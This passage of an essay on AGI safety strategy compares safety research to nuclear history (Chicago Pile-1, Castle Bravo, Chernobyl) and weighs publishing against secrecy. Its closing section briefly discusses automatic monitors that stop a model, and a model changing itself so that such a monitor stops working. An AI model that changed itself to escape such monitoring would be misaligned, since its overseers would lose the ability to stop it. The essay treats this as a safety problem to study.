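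The same could happen with all three kinds of understanding. A researcher who found out exactly when self-improvement becomes self-sustaining would also know how to start it, and one who understood how a model reasons could probably make it reason better. Byrnes's simple core of intelligence is an extreme case, because anyone who understood it completely could nearly build it. Goertzel wrote that people who fully accepted the Scary Idea shouldn't publish papers on how to build AGI. He said the institute avoided practical AGI work for the same reason.

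The best reply is that the outcome depends on whether people learn how to make AGI safe before they build it. Suppose they need ten years to learn this but only eight to build AGI. A research programme that cuts these times to six and seven years would make AGI arrive sooner, but people would know how to make it safe a year before it arrived instead of two years after. If the programme instead cut the time to build AGI to five years, people would still lack that knowledge when AGI arrived, and they would have less time to prepare.

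Whether research is worth the risk therefore depends on its subject. Methods for detecting deception probably do more for safety than for capability, but a general theory of learning could easily do the opposite. Companies already spend enormous amounts on making AI more capable, which makes safety researchers less likely to find a major improvement that nobody else would have found soon.

Researchers could keep dangerous findings secret, as Szilard did with his patent. But secrecy also keeps knowledge from people who need it. The staff at Chernobyl didn't know what had caused a 1975 accident at Leningrad in a reactor of the same type. Similarly, a company that kept quiet about how its AI had gone wrong could leave its competitors to repeat the mistake.

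Goertzel objected to waiting because delay also leads to deaths. He thought advanced AGI could cure diseases and protect people from other dangerous technologies, and he didn't believe humanity would stop developing technology anyway. This is a good argument against waiting for a proof that researchers may never find, but a much weaker one against waiting a few years for knowledge they have a realistic chance of getting.

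### When understanding would protect people

Understanding protects people if it is correct, arrives in time, shapes the system itself and reaches the people who build and run it. The nuclear cases met these conditions to very different degrees.

| Case | Accuracy | Timing | Safeguards in the system | Knowledge of those in charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 | Good, after measurements had corrected the first estimates | Days before the pile could run | Strips and rods that stopped the reaction | Fermi's team built and ran the pile |
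| Castle Bravo | Wrong by a factor of more than two | A prediction before the test, but an incorrect one | Nothing that could limit the explosion | The designers relied on the wrong prediction |
| Chernobyl | Correct about the rods | Three years before the accident | No correction of the fault | The operators did not understand the danger |

For AI, accuracy is the hardest condition to check. Fermi could approach the threshold slowly and compare his predictions with measurements from the pile every day. Developers can test a theory of goals on weaker systems, but they can't be sure the theory will hold for a far more intelligent system until somebody builds one. They would need safeguards that still worked if the theory was wrong, as the cadmium strips did when the first estimates of k were too low.

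Arriving in time means before the takeoff starts, unless the takeoff is slow enough for researchers to learn from its early stages.

The way developers build AI makes it hard to build this knowledge into the system. Soviet engineers could add absorbers to a reactor because they knew what each part did. Developers of language models can change the training, but they have to test the resulting model to find out what the change did. It would be easier to add a monitor that reads the model and stops it automatically, but the monitor would have to keep working as the model changed itself.

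The people who understand AI best may also not be the ones who build AGI. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he had never had much hope of going to an AGI project that was about to destroy the world and showing it results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project's own researchers would have to take the danger seriously from the start, far more seriously than any AI project did at the time.
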